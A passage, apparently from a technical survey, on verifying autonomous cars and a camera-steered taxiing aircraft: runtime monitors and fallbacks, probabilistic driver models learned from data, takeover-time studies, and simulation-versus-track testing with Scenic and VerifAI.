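| Centre, pointing left | those that make it turn right or go straight |

The assumption allows harmless errors. If the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right, an estimate of "centre, pointing right" is wrong but acceptable, because the controller turns left in both cases. Boeing has used rules of this kind to help write requirements for the network. Such requirements are normally hard to write because developers train these networks on examples, without a specification.

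Nobody can prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption for all images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose checking the assumption during operation. A monitor follows the sequence of estimates and stops the system if the next one violates the assumption. They confirmed with PRISM that, with this monitor, the modelled aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far, however bad the network is.

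That is a strong guarantee, and its proof removes an assumption about the camera, but it still depends on the model of the aircraft's motion. The monitor has no access to the true position, so it infers it from the starting point and the commands since then. If the aircraft started slightly to one side, or a wet surface made it turn less than the controller commanded, the monitor would apply the rules for the wrong row of the table.

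The monitor may also stop the aircraft often. At the published error rates, the chance that it stops the aircraft within two steps of the start is about 8%, the same as the chance that an unmonitored aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far in that model. The probability of a stop approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. An independent measurement of position would allow a less restrictive monitor.

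### Introspective environment modelling

Seshia's introspective environment modelling, the source of the earlier example of cars pulling out of a slow lane, is a more general form of this idea. The designer examines the system to find out which environments it can cope with. The problem is as follows:

Given a system S, a model Σ of its sensors and a property Φ, the problem is to find an assumption Ψ such that S satisfies Ψ ⇒ Φ in every environment consistent with Σ.

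When the environment's variables are unknown, Σ is the set of all sequences of readings the sensors could physically produce. The assumption Ψ may refer only to the system's own state, sensor readings and outputs, so it never refers to an object that the system cannot detect. Seshia also requires that software can check Ψ quickly during operation, ideally in fixed time and memory however long the system has been running, and that Ψ fails well before Φ does, so that there is time to act.

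The TaxiNet monitor has seven states, so it meets the first requirement, but it does not meet the second because it reacts to the same estimate that would cause the unsafe movement.

Seshia shows how to build in a delay with an example in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. Car A must follow car B and keep it in sight, while car C may get in the way. The road consists of numbered squares. At each step A and C can move up to two squares and B can move one. No controller can guarantee success, since C can always block A's view. An algorithm therefore draws a graph of all the ways in which the other cars could force a failure, and looks for the least costly set of moves to rule out, at least T steps before the failure. With T = 1, it produces an assumption in three parts, one of which is

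G((p_A = 4 ∧ p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 1) → ¬X(p_B = 8 ∧ p_C = 5)).

Here p_A is the square that car A occupies, G means "always" and X means "at the next step". In words, whenever A, B and C are on squares 4, 6 and 1, the next step must not take B to 8 and C to 5. If it does, A can lose sight of B one step later, so the system alerts the driver immediately.

A larger T gives the driver more time but produces more alerts. If a step lasts half a second and the driver needs 5 s, T must be 10, and many moves made ten steps before a possible failure are ordinary. Seshia also acknowledges that the algorithm scales poorly to large problems, needs a road divided into squares, and uses a very simple sensor model.

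### What the monitor can observe

A monitor can only check quantities it can measure. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. That condition was easy to monitor because the software can tell directly whether it has a signal. The developers also proved that the monitor's C code matched its specification, which removes one source of error but does not show that the specification covers the right dangers.

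"The camera image is good enough to steer by" is much harder to measure. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide the available monitors for camera-based landing into three types:

- Monitors of the operational design domain check the outside conditions. For rain, this could be a rain sensor, provided that someone thought to exclude rain from the domain.
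- Out-of-distribution monitors reject images that differ from the training data. They could catch a condition nobody listed, but an image can be unusual and harmless, or look ordinary and still mislead the network.
- Out-of-model-scope monitors look for abnormal behaviour inside the network or in its outputs. TaxiNet's guard is of this type. It learned its patterns from recorded errors, so, like the detectors of unannounced meals, it may miss a kind of error that was not in the recordings.

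Satellite navigation receivers can detect a faulty signal by comparing signals from more satellites than they need and finding the one that disagrees with the rest. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts this check to position estimates from a camera, and uses the estimated uncertainty to decide whether the landing system is fit to use. The check could miss some camera errors because, while satellites mostly fail separately, every point in an image comes through the same lens. Water on the lens could shift many points together, so that they still agree with each other.

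### Warning before harm

A correct alarm can come too late. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s (about 10 knots), 5 m to the right of the centre line and pointing 20° to the right. It is moving sideways at 1.7 m/s and will pass the 8 m limit in 1.8 s. If the camera takes two images a second and the guard raises an alarm after three rejections, the alarm sounds one second into those 1.8 s.

In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) write the assumptions about the environment once and generate from them both the model for the proof and the monitor that later checks the assumptions. This keeps the monitor consistent with the proof. They also give an example in which the warning comes at the same time as the danger.

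The example is a car with intelligent cruise control. The first environment model let the driver and the surroundings do anything, and the proof took 32 minutes and 4,906 states. The second model added two assumptions, that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. With these assumptions, the proof took 8 minutes and 1,677 states.

Next they changed the program so it no longer overrode a driver who accelerated. The safety property was now false in the first model, because a driver could keep accelerating towards danger. The property was still true in the second model, because its assumptions excluded such a driver. When the team ran the program in a simulator and accelerated in unsafe conditions, the car could crash. The monitor reported the violation as soon as the driver pressed the pedal.

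Such a report is useful at any time during testing, because developers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof. On the road, it would help only if it arrived while the car could still stop. Ferrando and colleagues also point out that a violated assumption is not always dangerous. A driver who touches both pedals at once may be in no danger, and a monitor that reacts to every violation would interrupt many safe journeys.

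### A fallback that is itself safe

When a monitor raises an alarm, a fallback has to keep the system safe, and the right fallback depends on what the aircraft is doing. Stopping is usually a good choice for a taxiing aircraft, although it could leave the aircraft across a runway. An aircraft about to land cannot stop and has to climb away.

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that after repeated rejections the system could slow down and notify an operator, or hand control to the pilot. Their calculation ends there, so the 0.4% risk with the guard excludes anything that goes wrong afterwards. If the guard allows three rejections and each image is independent, the chance of a handover is 0.6% at each step, or 2.3% over four steps. If one pilot in five then took over too late to keep the aircraft on the taxiway, the handovers would add almost 0.5 percentage points to the risk, about as much as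 the guard removed.

The one-in-five figure is invented, but late responses are likely. A pilot whose aircraft has been steering itself has to notice the alarm, find the centre line and work out which way the aircraft is drifting. The 1.8 s in the example above is less than half the 4 s that Boeing assumed for a 737 MAX pilot who was already flying by hand. The handovers would also tend to come in rain or darkness, when visibility is worse for the pilot as well.

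Handing control to the driver would achieve even less in the cruise-control example. Ferrando and colleagues list a human among the possible fallbacks when an assumption fails, but in this case the driver had broken the assumption and already had a foot on the accelerator.

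## Models of human drivers learned from data

The taxiing example used an invented one-in-five chance that a pilot takes over too late. For cars, researchers have tried to estimate such probabilities from recordings of people driving. A proof can then use these estimates instead of a guess, as long as it accounts for their uncertainty. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) was an early attempt.

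### Answering the phone in a simulator

Participants drove four courses in a simulator and produced just over an hour of training data. To distract them, a phone app prompted them to answer a call or a text message while driving. A Microsoft Kinect sensor tracked their wrists, elbows and shoulders, and the simulator recorded the steering angle every 30 ms. The paper gives results for three participants but describes the size of the whole group only as "multiple subjects".

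Sadigh and colleagues turned the recordings into a Markov chain as follows:

1. They sorted the recorded moments into 50 groups according to the next four seconds of road, including its curves, any obstacles and the car's position in its lane. They used k-means clustering, a simple form of machine learning that groups similar data.
2. They split each group into three according to the driver's posture over the previous two seconds, which gave 150 clusters.
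3. For each cluster, they took the steering that followed over the next 1.2 s and calculated where it would put a car travelling at about 60 mph (97 km/h).
4. They counted how many of these paths ended in the right lane, in the left lane or off the road. The shares became the probabilities of moving to the next state.

They then linked clusters to represent a road with a straight section, a right turn, a left turn and another straight section. One version had an obstacle just before the right turn. Each location on the road had an attentive state, with both of the driver's hands on the wheel, and a distracted state, with the driver holding a phone or texting.

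An hour of driving contains only 3,000 separate stretches of 1.2 s, or 20 per cluster on average. If drivers in some cluster leave the road 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 recorded paths leaves the road. The shares are therefore too rough to use as exact probabilities.

### How a checker finds the worst case

In a convex Markov chain, each state has a set of permitted probability distributions over the next state. "Convex" means that any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted, which makes the worst one easier to compute. The simplest kind is an interval Markov chain, which gives each probability a lower and an upper limit.

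Suppose a driver is in the right lane. The table shows, with invented numbers, what may happen in the next 1.2 s. "Risk from there" is the probability that a driver who reaches that location eventually leaves the road.

| Next location | Permitted probability | Risk from there | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the road | 0.02 to 0.08 | 100% | 0.08 |
| Left lane | 0.10 to 0.30 | 10% | 0.30 |
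| Right lane | 0.60 to 0.80 | 2% | 0.62 |

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes how to calculate the last column. The checker first assigns all outcomes their lower probability limits, which add up to 0.72. It then assigns the remaining 0.28 to the outcomes in order of danger, starting with the most dangerous and filling each up to its upper limit. The worst-case risk is 0.08 × 100% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.62 × 2%, or 12.2%. Starting with the safest outcome instead gives the best case, 5.4%. The checker repeats this for every state until the risks stop changing.

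Intervals allow several probabilities to be at their limits at once, even when the data make that combination very unlikely. A likelihood set excludes such combinations. If h is the recorded share of each outcome and f a candidate probability, the set contains every f for which

Σ h·log f ≥ β.

The sum measures how well f explains the recordings, and a lower β admits more candidates. In 2013, Puggelli, Li and colleagues showed in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* that a checker can handle both kinds of set efficiently. The earlier method for intervals built an equivalent model that could grow exponentially with the number of states.

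These methods usually assume that the sets for different states are independent, so the worst choice in one state does not restrict the choice in another. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) extends such checking to several decision-makers acting at once but still makes this assumption. The assumption leads to an over-approximation because it adds possibilities such as a driver who is unusually careless everywhere on the road.

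### Results for three drivers

Sadigh and colleagues computed the highest and lowest probability of four outcomes, separately for a driver who stays attentive and one who stays distracted:

- leaving the road;
- reaching the end without swerving;
- reaching the end without leaving the right lane;
- reaching the end without braking.

The published charts show that drivers were more likely to leave the road when distracted than when attentive, and that the obstacle increased the risk for all three people. The size of the effect of distraction varied from person to person, and so did driving style. The second driver often ended up in the left lane, while the third rarely braked.

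The computed risk of leaving the road was highest with interval uncertainty sets, lower with likelihood uncertainty sets, and much lower still with exact probabilities. Sadigh and colleagues considered the exact model too optimistic, the intervals too cautious and the likelihood sets a good compromise. But they did not compare the computed risks with how often the same people actually left the road, so we cannot tell from the experiment which model is most accurate.

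The widths of their intervals are also hard to justify. At what they call a 95% confidence level, a measured share of 0.2 becomes a range of 0.19 to 0.21, whether it comes from ten paths or a thousand. The usual 95% confidence interval for two paths out of ten runs from about 0.03 to 0.56. Raising their confidence level also makes the range narrower, which is the opposite of the usual effect. A measured share of zero stays zero, which is the same problem as with the errors that never occurred in TaxiNet's images.

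These faults come from how the researchers chose the sets, and an engineer could correct them with standard confidence intervals. But with 20 paths per cluster, the intervals would be so wide that an engineer might learn little about any driver from the results.

### Two missed takeover requests

Even a correct probability interval does not help if the model misrepresents how events depend on each other. Suppose an automated car asks its driver to take over, and the driver misses the request with a probability between 0.02 and 0.08. If the driver does not respond, the car asks again. An analyst who treats the two requests as independent multiplies the probabilities and concludes that the driver misses both with a probability of at most 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, or about 1 in 156.

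But whatever caused the first miss may still be there a few seconds later. If a driver who missed the first request has a 50% chance of missing the second, the probability of missing both is between 0.01 and 0.04. Even the lower figure exceeds the analyst's limit, and the upper one is more than six times that limit. The analyst's mistake was to assume that the two misses were independent. The interval was correct, and measuring the first response more precisely would not have revealed the mistake.

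These exact numbers would arise if drivers were engrossed in something else on 16% of occasions, missed half of all requests on those occasions, and missed none otherwise. They would then miss the first request 8% of the time and both requests 4% of the time.

One remedy is to add a state for "has already missed one request", with its own interval measured from second requests. Sadigh and colleagues' model similarly keeps a distracted driver distracted for the whole road. Another remedy, which Suilen and colleagues call a multi-environment model, is to use one Markov model for engrossed drivers and another for attentive ones, and to choose between them once, at the start. The worst case is then the engrossed driver, who misses both requests 25% of the time. To recover the 4% figure, the analyst would need to know how often drivers are engrossed.

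### How long drivers take to respond

Researchers have measured takeover times far more often than missed takeover requests. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times it collected averaged 2.72 s and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60 s countdown.

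They also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning time instead of shorter | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Audible request instead of visual only* | −1.41 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |

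(The starred rows rest on five or fewer studies.)

A takeover-time model fitted with one warning time may be wrong for another, because warning time affects how long drivers take. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, list an experiment in which drivers took 2.07 s on average with a 3 s warning and 3.47 s with an 11 s warning. The longer warning still increased the average time to spare from 0.9 to 7.5 s. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so the measured time reflects drivers' choices as well as their abilities.

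Averages are also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. In another experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 3.52 s on average to take over in heavy traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 s. If these times followed a normal distribution, about 1 driver in 680 would need longer than the 7 s warning commonly used in experiments. But takeover times typically have a longer tail on the slow side. With a log-normal distribution of the same mean and standard deviation, the figure would be about 1 in 90.

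Zhang and colleagues point out that studies excluded people who did not respond at all from their mean times, so those means do not cover the missed-request example. They also warn that their analysis cannot show what warning time is safe, since accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

Researchers disagree even about whether some factors lengthen or shorten takeover times. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a newer analysis of 51 studies, associates urgent requests with longer takeover times and heavy traffic with shorter ones, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both. Faster takeovers are not necessarily safer, since the newer analysis also links them to harsher manoeuvres and a moderate increase in crashes.

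### Bounds learned from counterexamples

For some proofs, a full model of the driver is unnecessary. If a car is changing lanes in front of another, it may be enough to know how hard the driver behind might accelerate. Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, learn such a limit by alternating between a search for failures and a fit to recorded driving:

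1. Start with the physical limits of the other car.
2. Use falsification to search for behaviour within the current limits that makes the automated car fail.
3. Break the failures into snapshots, each pairing a situation with an action by the other driver.
4. Fit a boundary that keeps every recorded human action on the permitted side and excludes as many of the failures as possible.
5. Repeat until the search finds no more failures.

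The boundary depends on the situation, so the permitted acceleration may be lower when the automated car is already moving across. The method comes with a statistical guarantee. If the boundary uses p features of the situation and N independent recorded actions, the probability that it wrongly excludes more than a share ε of new human actions is at most

Σ C(N, j)·ε^j·(1 − ε)^(N − j), summed over j from 0 to p + 2,

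where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from N. With ten features, about 2,300 independent recordings give 99% confidence that the boundary excludes no more than 1% of new actions. (A weaker formula applies when several boundaries work together.)

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated robots that had to stay within communication range. The search found no failures after five rounds. The second test was the lane change, using human driving data from a large US road trial. At first, the search could make the automated car fail by having the driver behind accelerate and block it. After four rounds, the learned limit excluded this behaviour and the search found no more failures. When the researchers removed collision avoidance from the automated car's controller, the search found a crash, so the limit had not excluded every dangerous situation.

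Chen and colleagues describe the lane-change controller as verified, although they checked it only by falsification. The guarantee covers only single snapshots. A five-second lane change with ten snapshots per second has 50 snapshots, and if the boundary excludes 1% of human actions, the chance that at least one of the 50 falls outside it could be as high as 50%. Consecutive snapshots of one driver are also not independent recordings. From the second round on, the failures come from a search whose limits depend on the same recordings, but the theorem treats those failures as given. Fitting the final boundary to fresh recordings would solve this last problem.

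The larger weakness is that the method excludes dangerous behaviour because it is absent from the data. Some drivers speed up to stop another car merging, and a dataset may contain few of them. The method collects no new human data, but the failures it excludes show where more recordings would be most valuable. Before accepting the limit, an engineer could search road data for drivers in those situations or recreate the situations in a simulator. This would follow Seshia and colleagues' advice to gather data actively when building an environment model.

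### Simulators and real roads

Nearly all the studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used simulators, and only five used a real car. A simulator crash hurts nobody, so participants may feel less need to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean time of 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the 2.72 s in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. The manufacturers used trained test drivers, which probably explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues argue that a simulator can still show the direction of an effect, such as whether holding a phone slows people down. This is useful to a designer, but a safety proof needs actual takeover times.

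In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected road recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with partial automation, which the driver must supervise at all times. They analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another car. Of the drivers' braking and steering responses, 65.6% began before the automation had switched off. Many drivers had received no request to take over, so there was no starting point for measuring their takeover time.

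The danger often continued after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one in front when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. A model that treats the situation as safe once the driver touches the brake would leave out this later danger.

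Wang and Zhou also fitted a formula for how hard drivers brake after taking over:

braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^(−0.22) × (c/s),

where v is the car's speed, s the gap and c the closing speed, with a delay of 0.34 s in the last two. At 25 m/s, with a 30 m gap closing at 5 m/s, it gives 2.7 m/s². They tested the formula on drivers whose data they had not used to fit it. Over five seconds, the typical error in the predicted gap was 1.34 m when the model knew how the car in front would move, and 1.84 m when it had to predict that too.

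Stating the error on new drivers improves on the 2014 study, but these figures are medians, so half of the takeovers had larger errors. A safety proof needs a margin that covers nearly all of the errors, which an engineer could derive from the same tests using conformal inference, as in the insulin studies. The recordings also include only takeovers that happened, so an engineer cannot use them to estimate how often a driver who should have taken over failed to do so.

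### Drivers who adapt to the automation

People change how they behave as they get used to a system, as the children with insulin pumps did. In takeover experiments, one earlier takeover shortens the next by about a second. Most of the studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis tested the same people repeatedly, so their average takeover times are probably too short for a driver facing a first takeover request. A short experiment also cannot reproduce months of uneventful driving, which may make people less watchful.

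Drivers also respond to how the automation drives. Wang and Zhou found that people were more likely to take over when their car was closing on the one in front faster than the braking formula predicted for a human driver. A software update that made the car brake earlier could therefore change when people intervene, in which case recordings made before the update would no longer describe their behaviour.

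*Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models one kind of adaptation directly, using data from a user study to build a Markov chain of how much automation people want as a situation develops. Like the chain of an insulin user's habits, this one bases the next state only on the current one and would need regular updates, here as trust builds over months. Engineers would also have to repeat the proof whenever an update moved behaviour outside the assumed limits.

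### One driver or the average driver

A model fitted to many drivers may describe none of them well. Sadigh and colleagues avoided this by building a separate model for each driver, which let them show that one tended to use the left lane and another rarely braked. But an individual model is fitted to less data, so its uncertainty sets should be wider, and it gives no information about other drivers.

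*Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) predicts a set of likely paths and can tailor it to an individual. It keeps the set small by discarding outliers up to a chosen probability. This is reasonable for predicting a driver's usual behaviour, but the discarded paths may include the swerve that is most important to cover in a safety proof.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) compares a fixed warning time of 7 s with one adjusted to the driver, and judges both by how much time people say they want. On a bad day, a driver may need more time than they would ask for, so a safe system would keep a fixed minimum for everyone and use the personal estimate only to warn earlier.

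## Testing automated cars in simulation and on a track

A complete automated car, with its sensors, neural networks and planning software, is too complex for most of the proofs described so far. Engineers therefore look for failures in simulation, where crashes cost little and hurt no one, and check some of the results with a real car. A driver model learned from recordings can control the other vehicles, but someone still has to decide which situations to simulate.

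### A pedestrian who may hesitate

*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a programming language for describing traffic scenes. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over what the people and vehicles in them do. Each run draws one concrete scene for a simulator. If the programmer writes only "Car", Scenic puts a car at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic. The programmer can narrow this, for example to a car 20 to 40 m ahead, and add conditions that every scene must meet.

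In one scenario, an automated car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses in front of it. The pedestrian walks in a straight line at 1 m/s, stops partway and then continues. Three parameters vary, and every value in each range is equally likely:

- the pedestrian starts 7 to 15 s after the car begins to move;
- the pedestrian walks 4 to 7 m before stopping;
- the pause lasts 1 to 3 s.

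The program is a stochastic environment model with only one pedestrian. It fixes the starting positions and the walking speed, and both these fixed values and the program's ranges are assumptions.

### How VerifAI searches for failures

VerifAI, a tool that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, describe, uses Scenic programs for falsification. It works in a loop:

1. Choose values for the scenario's parameters.
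2. Simulate the scenario with the car's own software in control.
3. Compute a robustness score, which measures how far the run was from breaking the safety property.
4. Record the values and the score, then choose new values.

If the property is that the car always stays more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian, the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 2.5 m. A negative score means failure. A run with a closest approach of 6 m scores 3.5, and one with a closest approach of 2.6 m scores 0.1. Both pass, but the second suggests that similar parameter values may produce a failure. An active search uses earlier scores to choose its next values, while a passive search, such as random sampling, does not.

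In one test, an automated car had to change lanes to avoid traffic cones and a broken-down car. The search could vary the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the automated car's speed and reaction time. It found that the neural network missed the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the automated car changed lanes too late and crashed.

Tests with VerifAI also revealed a weakness in TaxiNet, the network that steers an aircraft by camera. The tutorial slides *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021) report about 4,000 simulations with varying times of day, weather and starting positions. The aircraft strayed more than 1.5 m from the centre line in 45% of them and left the runway in 9%. Failures depended on the time of day, and further experiments showed that the aircraft's own shadow was the cause. Retraining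 the network on the same number of images as before, but chosen with VerifAI, cut the two rates to 17% and 0.6%.

Both discoveries depended on which parameters someone chose to vary. The search might have missed them if the colour of the car or the time of day had been fixed.

### From 1,294 simulations to 23 track runs

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used the hesitating-pedestrian scenario to test whether simulated failures recur with a real car. The car ran Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software that uses neural networks to detect obstacles in laser-sensor data. The simulator contained a detailed copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California.

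VerifAI drew 1,294 cases at random from the Scenic program, and 2% of them broke the 2.5 m limit. The team chose seven cases for the track. Two (F) had failed in simulation, three (M) had passed with parameter values close to those of failures, and two (S) had passed with parameter values close only to those of other passes. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

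| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

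Of the eight track runs of the two cases that had failed in simulation, five (62.5%) were unsafe, including at least one run of each case. In one unsafe run, the car braked, inched forward while the dummy paused, and hit it. Of the 15 track runs of the five cases that had passed in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were safe, and four of the five cases were safe in every run.

There were so few runs that, even if all of them were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 24% to 91% for the failures and 68% to almost 100% for the passes. The team also avoided a second group of simulated failures, with long start delays, because the track equipment made them hard to reproduce.

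Simulation was still a good way to choose tests. Each track run took 10 to 15 minutes, so if failures were as rare on the track as in simulation, random track runs would produce only one every 8 to 12 hours.

The robustness score was a rough guide. M3 had the second-largest margin in simulation, yet the car nearly hit the dummy in one of its track runs. The score also ranked the track failures in the wrong order, because the closest distance was 2.06 m in the collision and 1.58 m in a run without one. The team had measured from the centre of the car, which is longer than it is wide, so a pedestrian 2 m from the centre could be touching the front bumper or standing a metre from the side.

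### Why the simulation and the track disagreed

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two kinds of disagreement between simulation and reality. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not happen in reality, and it wastes engineers' time. False confidence, when the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, is more dangerous. The track experiment produced three false alarms and one case of false confidence.

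Few studies provide such counts. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported a rate of passes, failures or human interventions. The reviewers call for benchmarks that pair simulated runs with physical runs and report every combination of pass and fail.

Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes of the mismatch in their experiment:

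- The car may have started in a slightly different place because of GPS error.
- Someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, because the platform could not trigger itself.
- The simulator's physics and sensor data were imperfect.
- Apollo ran on different hardware in the car and in the simulation, which affected its timing.

To measure the difference that remained between simulation and track once the timing was right, the team simulated four track runs five more times each, using the parameter values recorded in each run. They compared the real and simulated paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths and counts a mismatch of 1 m or 1 s as 1. The distance averaged 5 to 11, depending on the run. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

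Engineers could carry a safety guarantee over from simulation to the track if the Skorokhod distance between the two were small enough. But the largest simulated margin in the seven cases was only 3.45 m, and Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to transfer a guarantee. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed by 1 to 4 on average. The simulator is deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

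The team also replayed the six unsafe track runs to find out what had gone wrong in the car. They attributed four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the impact.

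Simulation may be better at finding planning failures than perception failures. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. An indoor experiment with a small model car also suggests this. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared full simulation, the physical car with simulated sensor data, the physical car with virtual obstacles added to its real sensor data, and fully real driving. Runs varied less in full simulation than in reality. Differences in what the car sensed changed its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data came closest to fully real driving.

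### What clean runs can rule out

Suppose the car had passed all 1,294 simulated cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent random runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean result does not rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this approximation, 1,294 runs without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about 0.23%, and ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million such runs.

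The formula describes how often random draws would produce a failure, so it holds only for the distribution the draws came from. Suppose a car fails whenever a pedestrian pauses for more than 3.5 s. If the simulation draws pauses uniformly from 1 to 3 s, every run passes, however many there are. If the programmer widens the range to 1 to 5 s, 37.5% of runs fail on average.

The probabilities within the range also matter. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, so the car could still fail every time a pedestrian does something that the program draws in only 0.1% of runs. If 10% of the pedestrians outside a care home do it, the car would fail in 10% of its encounters there. An active search may find failures faster, but the formula does not apply because the search does not choose its cases at random.

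None of this covers what the program leaves out, such as a running child, a second pedestrian or someone who turns back. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out in their review that repeating simulations reduces sampling error but not errors in the simulator. Of the 15 track runs of cases that had passed in simulation, one was unsafe. That is 7%, about 30 times the 0.23% limit, although the team had chosen some of those cases because they were close to failures.

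### An environment learned from three seconds of driving

Building a simulator by hand takes expert knowledge of physics. In *Environment Imitation*, Shin, Shin and Bae (2022) instead train a neural network on logs of the real system to act as the environment. They tested this on a LEGO robot that follows the border between black and white paper. The network receives the last ten colour readings and steering actions and predicts the next reading. The robot's unchanged controller then responds to that prediction, and the loop repeats.

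The method uses imitation learning, which usually copies an expert's decisions, to copy the environment's responses. The most accurate version for this robot trained the network simultaneously to match the recorded readings directly and to fool a second network that classified readings as recorded or generated.

With three one-second logs, simulated and real driving agreed by 98.7% on a combined score for eight measures, such as how long the robot stayed near the centre. But a model that changed the readings at random already scored 82.5%, so the fall in error from 17.5% to 1.3% is more informative. A model trained on controllers that steer by 10°, 30° and 50° was also accurate for two controllers not in its training data, which steer by 20° and 40°. Both angles lie between the training values, so this test is easier than one with a completely new design.

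Each one-second test also started with ten real readings out of 25, which left little time for errors to build up. Shin (2023), in *Data-Driven Environment Model Generation Using Imitation Learning*, explains that small errors can accumulate because each prediction affects the next. The earlier study found no such problem in runs ten times as long. A more basic limit is that the model represents only how the environment responds to the robot. For example, a model trained only on logs of an empty road would never produce a pedestrian. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not be enough when the surroundings change or respond to something else.

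### Generated worlds and crash reports

Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a generative world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos, to generate the laser-sensor data that Waymo's cars would record. Waymo says this lets it simulate situations its fleet has never observed. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously by then, and the company's software had driven billions of miles in simulation.

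NVIDIA (2026) developed a similar model, OmniDreams, to overcome a weakness of simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive. If the recorded car went straight and the tested car turns right, the simulator may have no images of the side street. OmniDreams generates these images, but engineers have no recording of the street to check them against.

Language models can help with an earlier step, writing the scenario. Dreossi and colleagues wrote a Scenic program by hand to reproduce a 2017 crash in Arizona, in which a left-turning car hit an automated one. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes ScenicNL, which automates this by translating police crash reports into Scenic programs. Error messages from Scenic's compiler help the language model correct its syntax, but they cannot show whether it put the cars in the right lanes. A person can check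 that by reading the program. Checking is harder with a generator whose assumptions are spread across a neural network.

### Are the generated scenes realistic?

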